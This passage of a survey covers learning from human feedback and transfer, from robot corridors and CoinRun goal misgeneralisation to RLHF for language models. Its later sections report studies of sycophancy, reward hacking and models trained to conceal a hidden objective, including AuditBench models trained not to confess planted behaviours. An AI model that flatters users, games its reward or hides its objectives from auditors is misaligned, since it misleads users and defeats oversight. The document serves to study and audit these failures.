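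The vision-language network's labels are often wrong, so PrefVLM checks each one against the reward model's prediction. It keeps a label that fits the prediction well and reverses one that the reward model gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. It sends some of the doubtful cases in between to a person. The person's answers train the reward model and adjust a few extra layers added to the network. Without human answers, the network's labels produced no meaningful success.

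With 1,000 human labels, PrefVLM matched the performance of PEBBLE, an older method that uses only human comparisons, trained on 2,000 labels. Ghosh and colleagues then tested transfer on two pairs of tasks, from closing a door to closing a drawer and from closing a window to opening it. They began each new task with the layers adjusted on the old one. In results averaged over five runs, PrefVLM then needed 500 labels to match PEBBLE with 2,000.

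The fourfold saving overstates the effect of transfer. PrefVLM already needed only half as many labels as PEBBLE without any earlier task, so reuse accounts for at most the second halving. People also had to label the earlier task. If that took 1,000 labels, the two tasks together took 1,500, compared with 2,000 for learning both from scratch with PrefVLM. The saving is still useful, and it would grow if one earlier task could serve many later ones. The most direct comparison would be with PrefVLM given 500 labels and no earlier task.

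Ghosh and colleagues reused the adjusted vision-language network but trained the reward model afresh. A reward model for closing the window would have rewarded the wrong result when the task was to open it. The researchers specified the new goal in a new written description. The experiment is therefore evidence that a system can reuse what it has learned about how a scene looks, and that people can state a new goal in words, but it doesn't show that a learned reward carries a teacher's goal to another task.

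### Capable agents with the wrong goal

When someone moves the dock, the cell robot still steers and plans well, but it drives to the wrong end of the corridor. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) summarises the definition by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent earns a high reward in training and a low one after a change, while still acting capably, as if it were pursuing a different goal. Because the robot keeps its abilities, this failure can be more harmful and harder to notice than a loss of ability, such as skidding on a new floor.

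The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested with the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end and often missed the coin on the way. Agents made this mistake less often when the coin's position varied during training.

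The proportion of coins collected can hide the problem, because the agent runs into some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. When the agent missed a coin, it carried on to the right.

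These agents learned from the game's own reward, which was correct and immediate, so goal misgeneralisation is not specific to human feedback. Praise adds other problems, but even a teacher who made no mistakes would face the problem in the coin example.

Varying the training task helps only if agents pursuing different goals would then earn different rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that in CoinRun, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere in the level. An agent that just runs right can run past such a coin and lose the reward. In the corridor, moving the dock from cell 5 to cell 4 would not help, because a robot that starts in cell 1 and goes right would still reach it.

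Rare exceptions may not be enough either. Suppose a robot trains in 100 corridors, 99 with the dock at the right-hand end and one with the dock at the left, and always starts at the opposite end from the dock. The rule "go to the dock" is worth 0.729 in every corridor, while "go right" is worth 0.729 in 99 of them and 0 in the last, which averages 0.722. A learner that tries to maximise its average but stops within 1% of the best possible value could learn either rule.

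*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a learner to minimise its largest regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in an environment and the reward the policy gets there. Such a learner can't ignore the odd corridor, because "go right" has a regret of 0.729 there and "go to the dock" has none. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when a learner approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises its largest regret. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied layouts still went for the wrong goal. Methods that look for layouts with high regret were more robust, but they didn't find the ideal policy in every case.

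Applying this to a human teacher isn't straightforward. To find a layout with high regret, a program needs a figure for how much reward the learner could have earned there, which a game can supply. If only the teacher knows what the robot should do, someone has to judge its behaviour in each new layout, or the program has to rely on a reward model that may contain the same mistake.

*CoinRun* tries to avoid this problem with an algorithm called ACE, which kept learning from the changed levels without receiving any reward there. In a situation where the standard agent got stuck at the end, the ACE agent went back for the coin. But without rewards, the new levels can show only that reaching the end is no longer the same as getting the coin, not which one the designer wanted, so something else in the algorithm has to favour the coin.

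### Is transfer the job of feedback methods?

Someone who works on TAMER or COACH could reply that this is a matter of representation, meaning how the learner's situation is encoded. The cell robot and the dock robot received the same feedback and plan in the same way. They differ only because one represents its situation as a cell number and the other includes the dock. On this view, researchers who study feedback should study how to interpret it, and leave transfer to those who design or train the representation.

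There is good support for this. Ghosh and colleagues reused a representation from PrefVLM. Kaufmann and colleagues say that a compact representation of what matters to people may generalise better than one the learner develops while fitting preferences, because the learner's representation may contain accidental correlations.

But a good representation only makes it possible to learn the right rule. The coin agent could see the coin on its screen and still learned to run right. Even if the corridor robot can see the dock, "go to the dock" and "go right" both remain possible rules. To choose between them, the robot needs further evidence from the teacher's feedback, varied layouts or an assumption the designer builds in.

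Knox and Stone's maze experiment also shows that how a learner interprets feedback matters in itself. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 got round the obstacle nearly half the time, and those with a discount factor of 0.7 never did. Better representation can't explain this gap, because all the robots used the same kind of reward model and the same description of the maze. The discount factor may not account for the entire gap, though, because each robot had its own trainer, who may have adapted to that robot.

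The two jobs can't be separated completely, because people can teach the representation too. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method by Bobu and colleagues in which a person teaches one feature at a time by demonstrating movements that steadily increase or decrease it. To teach "distance from the dock", someone could steer the robot steadily away from the dock in several corridors. The learned feature still makes sense after the dock moves. Teaching this way is harder than pressing a button marked "good", because the person has to know which features matter and be able to demonstrate them.

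So the reply is right that better feedback alone won't produce transfer, but that doesn't justify leaving out the tests. An experimenter who never moves the dock won't find the fault, whether it is in the praise, the discount factor or the representation. The test takes little effort in a simulated corridor, and a failure would help the teacher decide what to do next, such as giving another lesson or telling the robot directly which things in the new task correspond to things in the old one.

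## People who tell the agent how two tasks correspond

After moving house, the robot's owners could teach it again from scratch or tell it that the new charging mat replaces the old dock. Such a statement is a task mapping, which pairs objects, states or actions in the new task with those in the old one so that the learner can look up what it already knows.

Formally, a mapping consists of two functions. One, f, assigns each state s of the target task a state f(s) of the source task. The other, g, does the same for actions. The learner can then start the target task with the estimates

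Q_target(s, a) = Q_source(f(s), g(a))

The agent can also reuse only its old policy. In state s, it finds the action that policy would take in f(s), then takes the target action that g pairs with that action.

### A charging mat in a new flat

Suppose the new flat has a hallway of seven cells, A to G from north to south. The robot starts in cell D and can go north or south. The charging mat is in cell A, and a grey shoe cabinet that looks much like the old dock is beside cell G.

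If an owner tells a program that the mat corresponds to the dock, the program can work out the rest by counting moves. Cell D is three moves from the mat, so it corresponds to cell 2 of the old corridor, which was three moves from the dock. Going north, towards the mat, corresponds to going right, towards the dock. A careless owner, or a program that compares appearances, might pair the cabinet with the dock instead.

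| Cell in the new flat | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell, if the mat is the dock | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Old cell, if the cabinet is the dock | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the good mapping, the robot starts in cell D with estimates of 0.81 for going north and 0.656 for going south, and it reaches the mat in 3 moves. A robot that chooses by coin flip needs 30 on average. The mapping doesn't help in cells F and G, because no cell in the old corridor was that far from the dock.

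With the bad mapping, the two estimates are swapped, and the robot heads south. If it copied only the policy, it never charges, because the policy sends it back to G whenever it wanders into F. If it copied the estimates and keeps learning, its first unrewarded step into G lowers the estimate for that step from 1 to 0.5, but it still has to lower the other false estimates. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no deliberate exploration, it needs at least 33 moves to reach the mat, so the bad mapping is worse than no mapping.

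### A medium both sides can interpret

*Knowledge Transfer from a Human Perspective*, the 2017 source of the two complaints about feedback methods, argued that a person and an agent need a medium both can interpret, because a person can't read a table of action values and an agent can't read a person's intuitions. The study proposed object mappings as the medium and tested them as advice to human players of video games. Good mappings helped in some games but hurt players who misunderstood them.

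A correct mapping could mislead someone if it pairs two objects without specifying which properties carry over. Suppose a player who knows Pac-Man hears that the robots in a new game correspond to the ghosts. They might avoid the robots, or they might look for a pellet that makes the robots edible.

The test shows that people can use an object mapping, which matters if they are to understand what the agent transfers. It is weaker evidence about agents, because people interpret advice using what they already know about keys, ladders and monsters. An agent applies a mapping exactly as programmed, so any misunderstanding is more likely to be the person's, about what the agent will do with it.

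*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) instead calls action the only prominent unit of knowledge that all agents, human or artificial, can exchange. Its example is a system that gives hints to people playing a game. The system can't transfer its internal knowledge to the player, but it can tell them what to do next. An action also leaves less room for misunderstanding than a statement like "the robots are ghosts", but it covers only one moment, while a mapping covers the whole task. Agents that differ also still need a common action language, which amounts to a small task mapping. For example, someone has to pair the robot's "right" with "north" before it can be used in a hallway that runs north to south.

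Programs can also find a mapping themselves. *Transfer Learning Through Analogy In Games* (2011) describes programs that align two games by their common structure, following a psychological theory of how people draw analogies. Braylan and Miikkulainen, in *Object-Model Transfer in the General Video Game Domain*, had agents learn models of how each object in a game behaves and reuse them in unfamiliar games. The agents predicted events more accurately than a comparable control and explored more efficiently.

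The robot couldn't tell from structure alone which object in the new flat corresponds to the dock. The dock stood at one end of a corridor, and both the mat and the cabinet stand at one end of a hallway. The robot could find out which one charges it by visiting both, but the owner already knows and could tell it.

The agent and a person can also split the work. In *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues had the agent analyse its own experience in the source task and extract rules about when an action succeeds. A person supplied the mapping between the tasks, and the agent used the translated rules as advice, which could help it even if they were imperfect. This division suits their abilities, because an agent can search thousands of recorded moves for rules, while a person can see at a glance how the tasks correspond.

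### Demonstrations summarised as rules

Even when the task stays the same, the person and the agent may perceive it differently. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability* (Taylor, Suay and Chernova, 2011) deals with this problem in a robot soccer game called Keepaway. Three keepers try to keep the ball from two opponents on a small pitch. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to the nearer or further teammate. The reward is the time the ball stays in play. The agent receives 13 numbers, such as distances and angles between players, while the human teacher watches a picture of the pitch and presses keys.

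Human-Agent Transfer has three steps. First, the teacher plays while the program records the 13 numbers and the chosen action at each decision. Second, another program looks for a short list of if-then rules that reproduces the teacher's choices. Third, the learner practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, biased by the rules. The rules come from the teacher's play but are in the learner's terms, so nobody has to translate what the teacher saw.

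One teacher played twenty games in less than three minutes, and these yielded four rules. The rules matched more than 87% of the teacher's choices in recordings held back for testing. That figure is hard to judge because the keeper held the ball whenever the teacher pressed nothing, so a rule of always holding would probably have matched many of the choices too.

The researchers tried three ways of using the rules. The first added a bonus to the estimate for the action that the rules recommended. The second gave the learner an extra action, "do what the rules recommend". In the third, the learner followed the rules with a probability that shrank over time. In the first two, the learner also had to follow the rules for its first 100 games.

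| | Seconds gained at the start | Seconds per game at the end | Simulated hours to reach 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | – | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Bonus | 0.57 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Extra action | −0.29 | 16.0 | 8.57 |
| Shrinking probability | −0.30 | 15.2 | 7.9 |

All three methods collected significantly more total reward than the learner without demonstrations, but only the extra action significantly improved final performance. So the demonstrations mainly saved time. The largest saving was 5.6 simulated hours, or about 28 minutes of computing. The same saving would matter far more on a physical robot, which can't practise faster than real time.

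All the learners outplayed the teacher, who kept the ball for 10.4 seconds on average. Even the learner without demonstrations did, so this result isn't evidence for the method.

Taylor and colleagues also handicapped a teacher, once by running the game at about five times normal speed and once by forbidding the longer pass. The learners still collected more total reward than the one without demonstrations. However, learners given the fast demonstrations initially kept the ball for 2.37 seconds less than a learner with no help, so Taylor and colleagues' claim that the method can use poor data "without negative effects" is too strong.

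The paper also suggests that the number of demonstrations may matter more than their quality, because a learner started worse with 10 of the first teacher's games than with all 20. But the 10 games, picked at random, happened to be poor ones, averaging 7.5 seconds instead of 10.4, so the comparison changed both quantity and quality. The study had only three teachers, and one had studied Keepaway for years.

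Human-Agent Transfer passes knowledge from a person to an agent within one task. To reuse the rules in a new task, someone would have to translate them with a task mapping, and how well that works depends on what the rules refer to. For example, "if the dock is to the right, go right" becomes "if the mat is to the north, go north", but "if the cell number is below 5, go right" has no sensible translation. Taylor and colleagues left open how similar the two tasks would have to be.

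A later version, *Human-Agent Transfer from Observations* (Banerjee and Racharla, 2020), covers learners that see the states a demonstrator passes through but not the actions. This is common when a robot watches a person, because the robot can't record the person's muscle movements.

### A few hints instead of a full mapping

A full mapping is tedious to state when there are many objects. Goel, Fitzgerald and Parashar (2020), in *Analogy and metareasoning*, describe a method called mapping by demonstration, in which the teacher gives a few pairs and the robot infers the others.

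The teacher first guides the robot's arm through a task, such as stacking cups. The robot is then given a new set of cups and asks "Where do I go next?" The teacher hands it the next cup, or points to where the cup in its hand should go. Each answer matches an object in the new scene to the one the robot used at the same step of the demonstration.

The robot has to find out which feature of the objects matters, because that depends on the task. Suppose it learned to stack a small red, a medium green and a large blue cup, and it now has three others:

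| Old cup | Partner by size | Partner by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Small red | Small blue | Medium red |
| Medium green | Medium red | Large green |
| Large blue | Large green | Small blue |

Three cups allow six possible mappings. If the teacher hands over the small blue cup first, that rules out four of them. The hint is also consistent with matching by size but not by colour, so the robot can pair the remaining cups by size and finish without more help. If the task were to sort by colour, the teacher would have handed over the medium red cup, and every pair would have been different.

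The number of possible mappings grows quickly with the number of objects. Seven objects allow 5,040, and one hint reduces that to 720. The robot scores every possible pair of objects on seven features, discards the mappings and features that contradict the hints, and picks the best remaining combination. If the two best mappings have nearly the same score, it asks for another hint.

In simulated tasks with seven objects, the method solved significantly more problems within the first four hints than a version that discarded mappings that the hints contradicted but didn't infer the feature. *Situated Mapping for Transfer Learning* also reports that a physical robot needed help with only the first of 14 steps in a sorting task and the first 5 of 12 in an assembly task. Assembly may need more hints because a part's role doesn't always follow from one visible feature.

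The simulated hints were always correct, but Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a real teacher could misinterpret the task, or the robot could misinterpret the teacher. If the teacher in the stacking task reached for the medium red cup by mistake, the robot would infer that colour matters and get all three pairs wrong. It would also have discarded the correct mapping, so later hints would contradict every mapping it had left. A robot could recover if it instead lowered the probability of a mapping after a conflicting hint, as Advise does after a conflicting signal.

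A robot can know which object to use without knowing how to use it. Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz (2021), in *Abstraction in data-sparse task transfer*, distinguish changes in how a scene looks, where things are, and how the robot has to interact with them. If someone replaces the bowl in a scooping task, the robot has to aim somewhere else, but if someone replaces the scoop, it has to plan its whole movement again. Their experiments indicate that the more widely a task representation applies, the more information the robot needs to use it in a new scene. They leave out changes to the goal, so a robot that had learned to stack cups couldn't use this approach to learn to unstack them.

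In *Human-guided Trajectory Adaptation for Tool Transfer*, a teacher corrects the robot's movements while it repeats a familiar task with a new tool. The robot uses the corrections to learn how the new tool relates to the old one. After one round of corrections, it reached at least 85% of the maximum performance in 83% of the combinations of tool and task. It can also apply what it learned to other tasks it knew with the old tool, so the same corrections may help with more than one task.

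### Similarities stated by the designer

Instead of pairing one thing with another, a person can state how much alike two situations are. When the learner corrects the estimate for one action, it makes a smaller correction for similar ones. If the correction term in Q-learning is δ and the stated similarity is σ, a number between 0 and 1, the similar estimate changes by

α × σ × δ

Suppose the designer of the corridor robot states that going right in one cell is like going right in any other, with σ = 0.5. When the robot first docks, δ is 1, so with α = 0.5 the estimate for going right rises to 0.5 in cell 4 and to 0.25 in cells 1 to 3. The robot then goes right everywhere after one trip, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs four trips. If there were stairs to the right of cell 2, the same statement would make the robot more likely to fall down them.

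Similarity can also connect two tasks. A designer who expects the dock to move could say that going left with the dock on the left is like going right with the dock on the right. Feedback for either move would then count partly for the other, as long as the robot's state includes the dock's position.

In *Leveraging Human Knowledge in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Rosenfeld et al. (2017) proposed a method based on the psychology of similarity and reported that, in tests with human subjects, it was effective and efficient for both expert and non-expert designers. This is useful evidence because researchers had generally ignored how much effort such methods require of their users. But even a non-expert designer has to know how the program describes a state, which the owner of a cleaning robot would find much harder than handing it a cup.

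### Descriptions in words

A written description can connect tasks without anyone comparing them. In *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan et al. (2018) gave agents short texts about the things in each environment. An agent learned how the words related to events and rewards, then used this to predict what would happen in a new environment from its description.

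Suppose a robot has worked in flats with descriptions such as "the dock charges you" and "the cat wanders about". In a new flat, it reads "the mat charges you". It can then expect a reward on the mat before ever going to it, without anyone mentioning the dock.

Describing each task takes less work than mapping pairs of tasks when there are many of them. Ten tasks need ten sets of descriptions, but they form 45 pairs, each of which might need its own mapping. The person describing a new task also doesn't need to know the earlier ones. However, the agent needs enough earlier tasks with descriptions to learn what the words mean, and a phrase that wasn't in those descriptions may not help it at all.

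Narasimhan et al. report absolute improvements of up to 14% in average reward and up to 11.5% in initial reward over earlier models. These are the best results across several environments, so the typical gain was smaller. They compared their system with other models, so their results don't show whether a description works better than a mapping from someone who knows both tasks.

PrefVLM was also given its goals in words, but it didn't need a series of described tasks because its vision-language network had already learned to connect words with images.

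### What the person can check

| Medium | What the person must know | What the agent must represent | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object mapping | Both tasks | Objects as separate things | The pairs |
| Demonstrations turned into rules | How to do the task | Measurements that the rules can test | The rules, if the measurements make sense to them |
| A few hints | The next object to use | Objects and their features | Each object the robot picks next |
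| Stated similarity | How the program describes a state | States that the designer can compare | The similarities they wrote |
| Text | What things in the new task do | Links between words and events | The text, but not what the agent made of it |

The rules are written in the learner's own terms, so the learner can use them directly, but they are hard for the teacher to read. One of the four rules in Keepaway, for example, is to take action 1 if variable 11 is between 74.84 and 76.26 and variable 3 is at most 5.99. A teacher who had just played the game by eye couldn't tell whether they had played that way.

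For most of the media in the table, the person can check what they told the agent more easily than what the agent does with it. Ramakrishnan and Shah pointed out this gap in 2016. They found that the designers of transfer methods hadn't aimed to explain the transfer to a person, and they wanted agents to show how they had adapted old knowledge so that people could correct it. Mapping by demonstration could do this with little extra work, since the robot already computes a complete mapping. In the new flat, the robot could display "cabinet = dock" before its first move, which would let the owner fix the mistake at once. An owner who only watched the robot drive south would know that something was wrong, but not what.

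This display works because "cabinet" and "dock" mean the same to the owner and the robot. Researchers call the general problem representation alignment: making the features an agent uses match the ones that matter to people. Mapping by demonstration solves a small part of it by choosing among features that the designer has built in. Goel and colleagues note that a robot may be able to record an object's colour but not its brand. If the teacher sorts tins by brand, the hints seem to contradict each other, however careful the teacher is. The robot would first have to learn a new feature, for instance by the method of Bobu and colleagues.

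Some recent robotics research reduces what the person has to state by taking the correspondence from the objects themselves. *Geometrically-Aware One-Shot Skill Transfer of Category-Level Objects* (2025) presents a system that derives geometric descriptions from a single human demonstration and uses them to handle unfamiliar objects. *Affordance Transfer Across Object Instances* (2026) also carries demonstrated interactions over from one object to others, with little computation. (An affordance is something an object lets you do with it, such as pour from it.)

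Matching objects by shape should save the teacher a good deal of work with many household objects, because a robot that has learned to lift one mug by its handle can look for the handle on the next. It helps less when two objects have the same purpose but different shapes. An upright dock and a flat mat have almost no geometry in common, so a robot that relied on shape would choose the shoe cabinet instead of the correct match.

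## Human ratings in the training of language models

A language model and the person who rates its answers use the same language, so the rater doesn't have to translate between two tasks. The rater reads two answers and picks the better one, but doesn't see how that choice changes the model. The model then has to apply the choice to questions that no rater has read.

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next piece, and the model is the policy. People usually rate whole answers, so it is simplest to treat each answer as a single action.

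### From a rating to a changed model

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has five steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), people or existing models write these examples.
2. The model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
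3. People choose the answer they prefer.
4. Developers fit a reward model to the choices, with the pairwise formula that Christiano and colleagues used for robots and Atari games.
5. The model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

As *From Weights to Words* (2026) notes, some developers replace the reinforcement learning with a formula that they can optimise directly.

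The last step needs a safeguard. The reward model is only reliable for answers like those people compared, and a model that chases its score will drift towards answers unlike them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, the model receives

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability at the start, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest average result gives each answer a probability proportional to

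π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose someone asks whether their business plan is good. The starting model gives a frank answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the frank answer 1 and the flattering one 3.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.2 | Over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the flattering answer becomes more common until the penalty has reduced its score from 3 to 1.49. By then the frank answer has become rarer, which raises its score from 1 to 1.49. The two scores are now equal, so training shifts the model no further.

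The penalty limits how far the model moves, whether the move is good or bad. If the reward model had correctly scored the second answer higher, the same β would hold back an improvement.

### What the rater can't see

The rater doesn't have to be present continuously, and the agent never has to wait for them. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this key to making the method practical. A TAMER or COACH trainer, by contrast, has to watch the learner as it acts.

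The rater also avoids some of the trainer's problems. The answers are already finished, so there is no reaction time to correct for. The rater can compare the two answers, so they don't have to judge against the learner's past performance, as the dog trainers partly did.

Trainers can learn from what the robot does next. Sophie's teachers stopped clicking on objects when they noticed that this didn't work. MacGlashan's trainer could see from the wheeled robot's behaviour that one lesson had succeeded, and so could build the next on it. A rater who prefers a cautious medical answer, however, never finds out whether the language model learned to be careful about medicine or to add warnings to everything.

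Users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button know even less about the model they are teaching. They see one answer, and their click is evaluative feedback, as in the early systems. It may mean "this is correct", "thank you" or "I like being told this", and many users probably don't think of themselves as teaching.

### How much people still rate

As of 2026, human choices are one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, for instance against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model grade each answer against it.

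Rubrics reduce the number of answers people have to read, but often depend on people at another stage. Six specialists in travel planning and research writing wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026). *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains its AI judge on pairwise preference data, so the judge has to rank answers in the same order people did. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grader on the median score from several leading models instead of human judgments.

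Human ratings are also used to check automatic judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. Instead, two of its authors graded answers from 24 points in the training runs, and their scores differed from the automatic judge's by 0.095 on average on a 0-to-1 scale. This is fairly close agreement, but the check was small and the two authors were testing their own judge.

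The largest developers still pay for ratings. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's training and safety, that it uses workers from outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. The summary adds that Anthropic may train on chats that users report with the thumbs buttons, and that it used synthetic data from other models.

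Human ratings are still used, but their share of the training signal is unclear. The training summary doesn't state how much preference data was used or whether people or models made the choices. OpenAI's 2025 account lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval, among others, but not their weights.

### Reading the preference data

A dataset of human ratings contains the raters' choices but usually not their reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to recover the reasons as a short list of principles, or "constitution". A language model proposes principles that would explain the choices. A program then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and discards any that fail a test. A language model that follows a good list should make the same choices as the original raters.

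In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets with six language-model setups. A language model given the list of principles reproduced 64.5% of choices it hadn't seen, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers replaced the model with a majority vote among the principles, accuracy was 60.7%, and the two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time.

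The two methods disagree because a list doesn't settle conflicts between its own principles. "Prefer correct answers" and "prefer short answers" don't decide between a long correct answer and a short mistaken one, so the choice depends on the language model's judgement. Even with a single principle, different models agreed on which answer it favoured only 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% when the same model applied it twice. A developer reading the list therefore learns about both the raters and the model that interprets it. Better-worded principles raised the agreement between the two methods to 78.4% but hardly improved accuracy.

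In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the answers rather than from proposed reasons for preferring them. For each pair of answers, they convert both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtract one list from the other. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into a few recurring components. It finds 32 features per dataset, about four of which apply to any given pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

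They applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the effects:

| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF, an older dataset on helpfulness and harm | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
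| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |
| Community Alignment, a dataset on values | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

LMArena visitors tended to choose answers that complied with toxic requests over answers that correctly refused them, while HH-RLHF raters preferred the refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, and a model trained on the mixture gets contradictory feedback on whether to refuse toxic requests.

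The features accounted for about two thirds of the signal that an ordinary reward model could find in the raters' choices. In 5,000 pairs where raters explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features describe something real, but Movva and colleagues caution that they are correlated with the choices and need not have caused them. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the method can't show how raters weigh a pleasant style against a mistake in arithmetic.

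Their method also shows what a dataset couldn't have taught. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, people's choices can't show what they think of politeness, however many choices are collected. For the same reason, more praise in the original corridor couldn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the dock".

### Reading the reward model

A reward model can add its own errors to those in the data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that the well-known biases related to length, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and overconfidence all persisted. They also found biases towards the style of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position. A simple correction inside the model reduced some of these biases but not others.

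Some of the bias is already in the comparisons. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference benchmark RewardBench 2 for superficial cues to the preferred answer. In the mathematics part, an instructive-sounding opening predicted that answer better than correctness did, and headings were a cue in the part on facts.

Other methods explain the scores themselves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six ways a learner might exploit it, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. Further training against these weaknesses made three reward models harder to exploit and left their general ability largely intact. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) identifies features inside the reward model, such as attention to privacy and respect. Another language model names these features, so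 developers have to trust its interpretation.

*From Weights to Words* asks raters to give their reasons in words, and language models then condense these into a few named scales. This could help with the rater's problem as well as the developer's, because someone who writes "I chose this because it cites the law" rules out many other lessons that could be drawn from the choice. But people can't always report their reasons accurately, so their explanations add evidence without settling why they made a choice.

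### Searching the trained model

A language model doesn't necessarily learn the behaviour its reward model favours. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams look for it, to test whether auditors could find out what a model had learned.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those quirks, so that its objective became to get high ratings from reward models, and trained it not to admit this. The four teams knew only that something might be wrong. Three found the objective by searching the training data, examining the model's internal features and provoking it into revealing itself. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model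 and didn't find the objective.

The result is encouraging about what auditors can do with full access, but they examined one model with one planted fault, and the documents used to plant it were in the training data, where the auditors could find them. A fault that arose from thousands of ratings would have no such documents describing it. The fourth team's position is also the closest to that of an ordinary rater or user.

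In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four models, using two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent that could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
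|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that made the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The best tool found the planted behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents. The gain was modest on models that had learned it from example conversations, and it mostly disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could have a tool that revealed the right evidence and still fail to use it well, much like the human teachers who ignored information they had about their learner.

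None of the 14 behaviours came from human ratings, so the success rates may not carry over to faults that human ratings cause. Ten guesses is also a generous allowance for an auditor who knows there is something to find.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers can also inspect. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

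### Prompts that nobody rated

Developers rely on transfer whenever they release a model, because users will ask it things that no rater has judged. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured a case in which transfer helped. They trained a model on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Its summaries of news articles were nearly as good as the human-written reference summaries, even without further training on news.

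This is real transfer, but it is more like the blocked corridor than the moved dock, because the texts changed while the goal stayed the same.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on choices made by visitors to LMArena, then tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, which those visitors hadn't rated. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The reward model had learned the visitors' dislike of refusals and applied it to new prompts, with harmful results.

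They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in the other areas. So a developer who knows what the ratings contain can change what the reward model learns from them. But 46.2% is still a poor score, and they tested only the reward model, not a language model trained on its rewards.

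The sustainability result shows how a reward model could learn a lesson that raters did not intend. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is unlikely to explain the result. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers about solar panels. They flag this as a risk but did not measure whether it happens.

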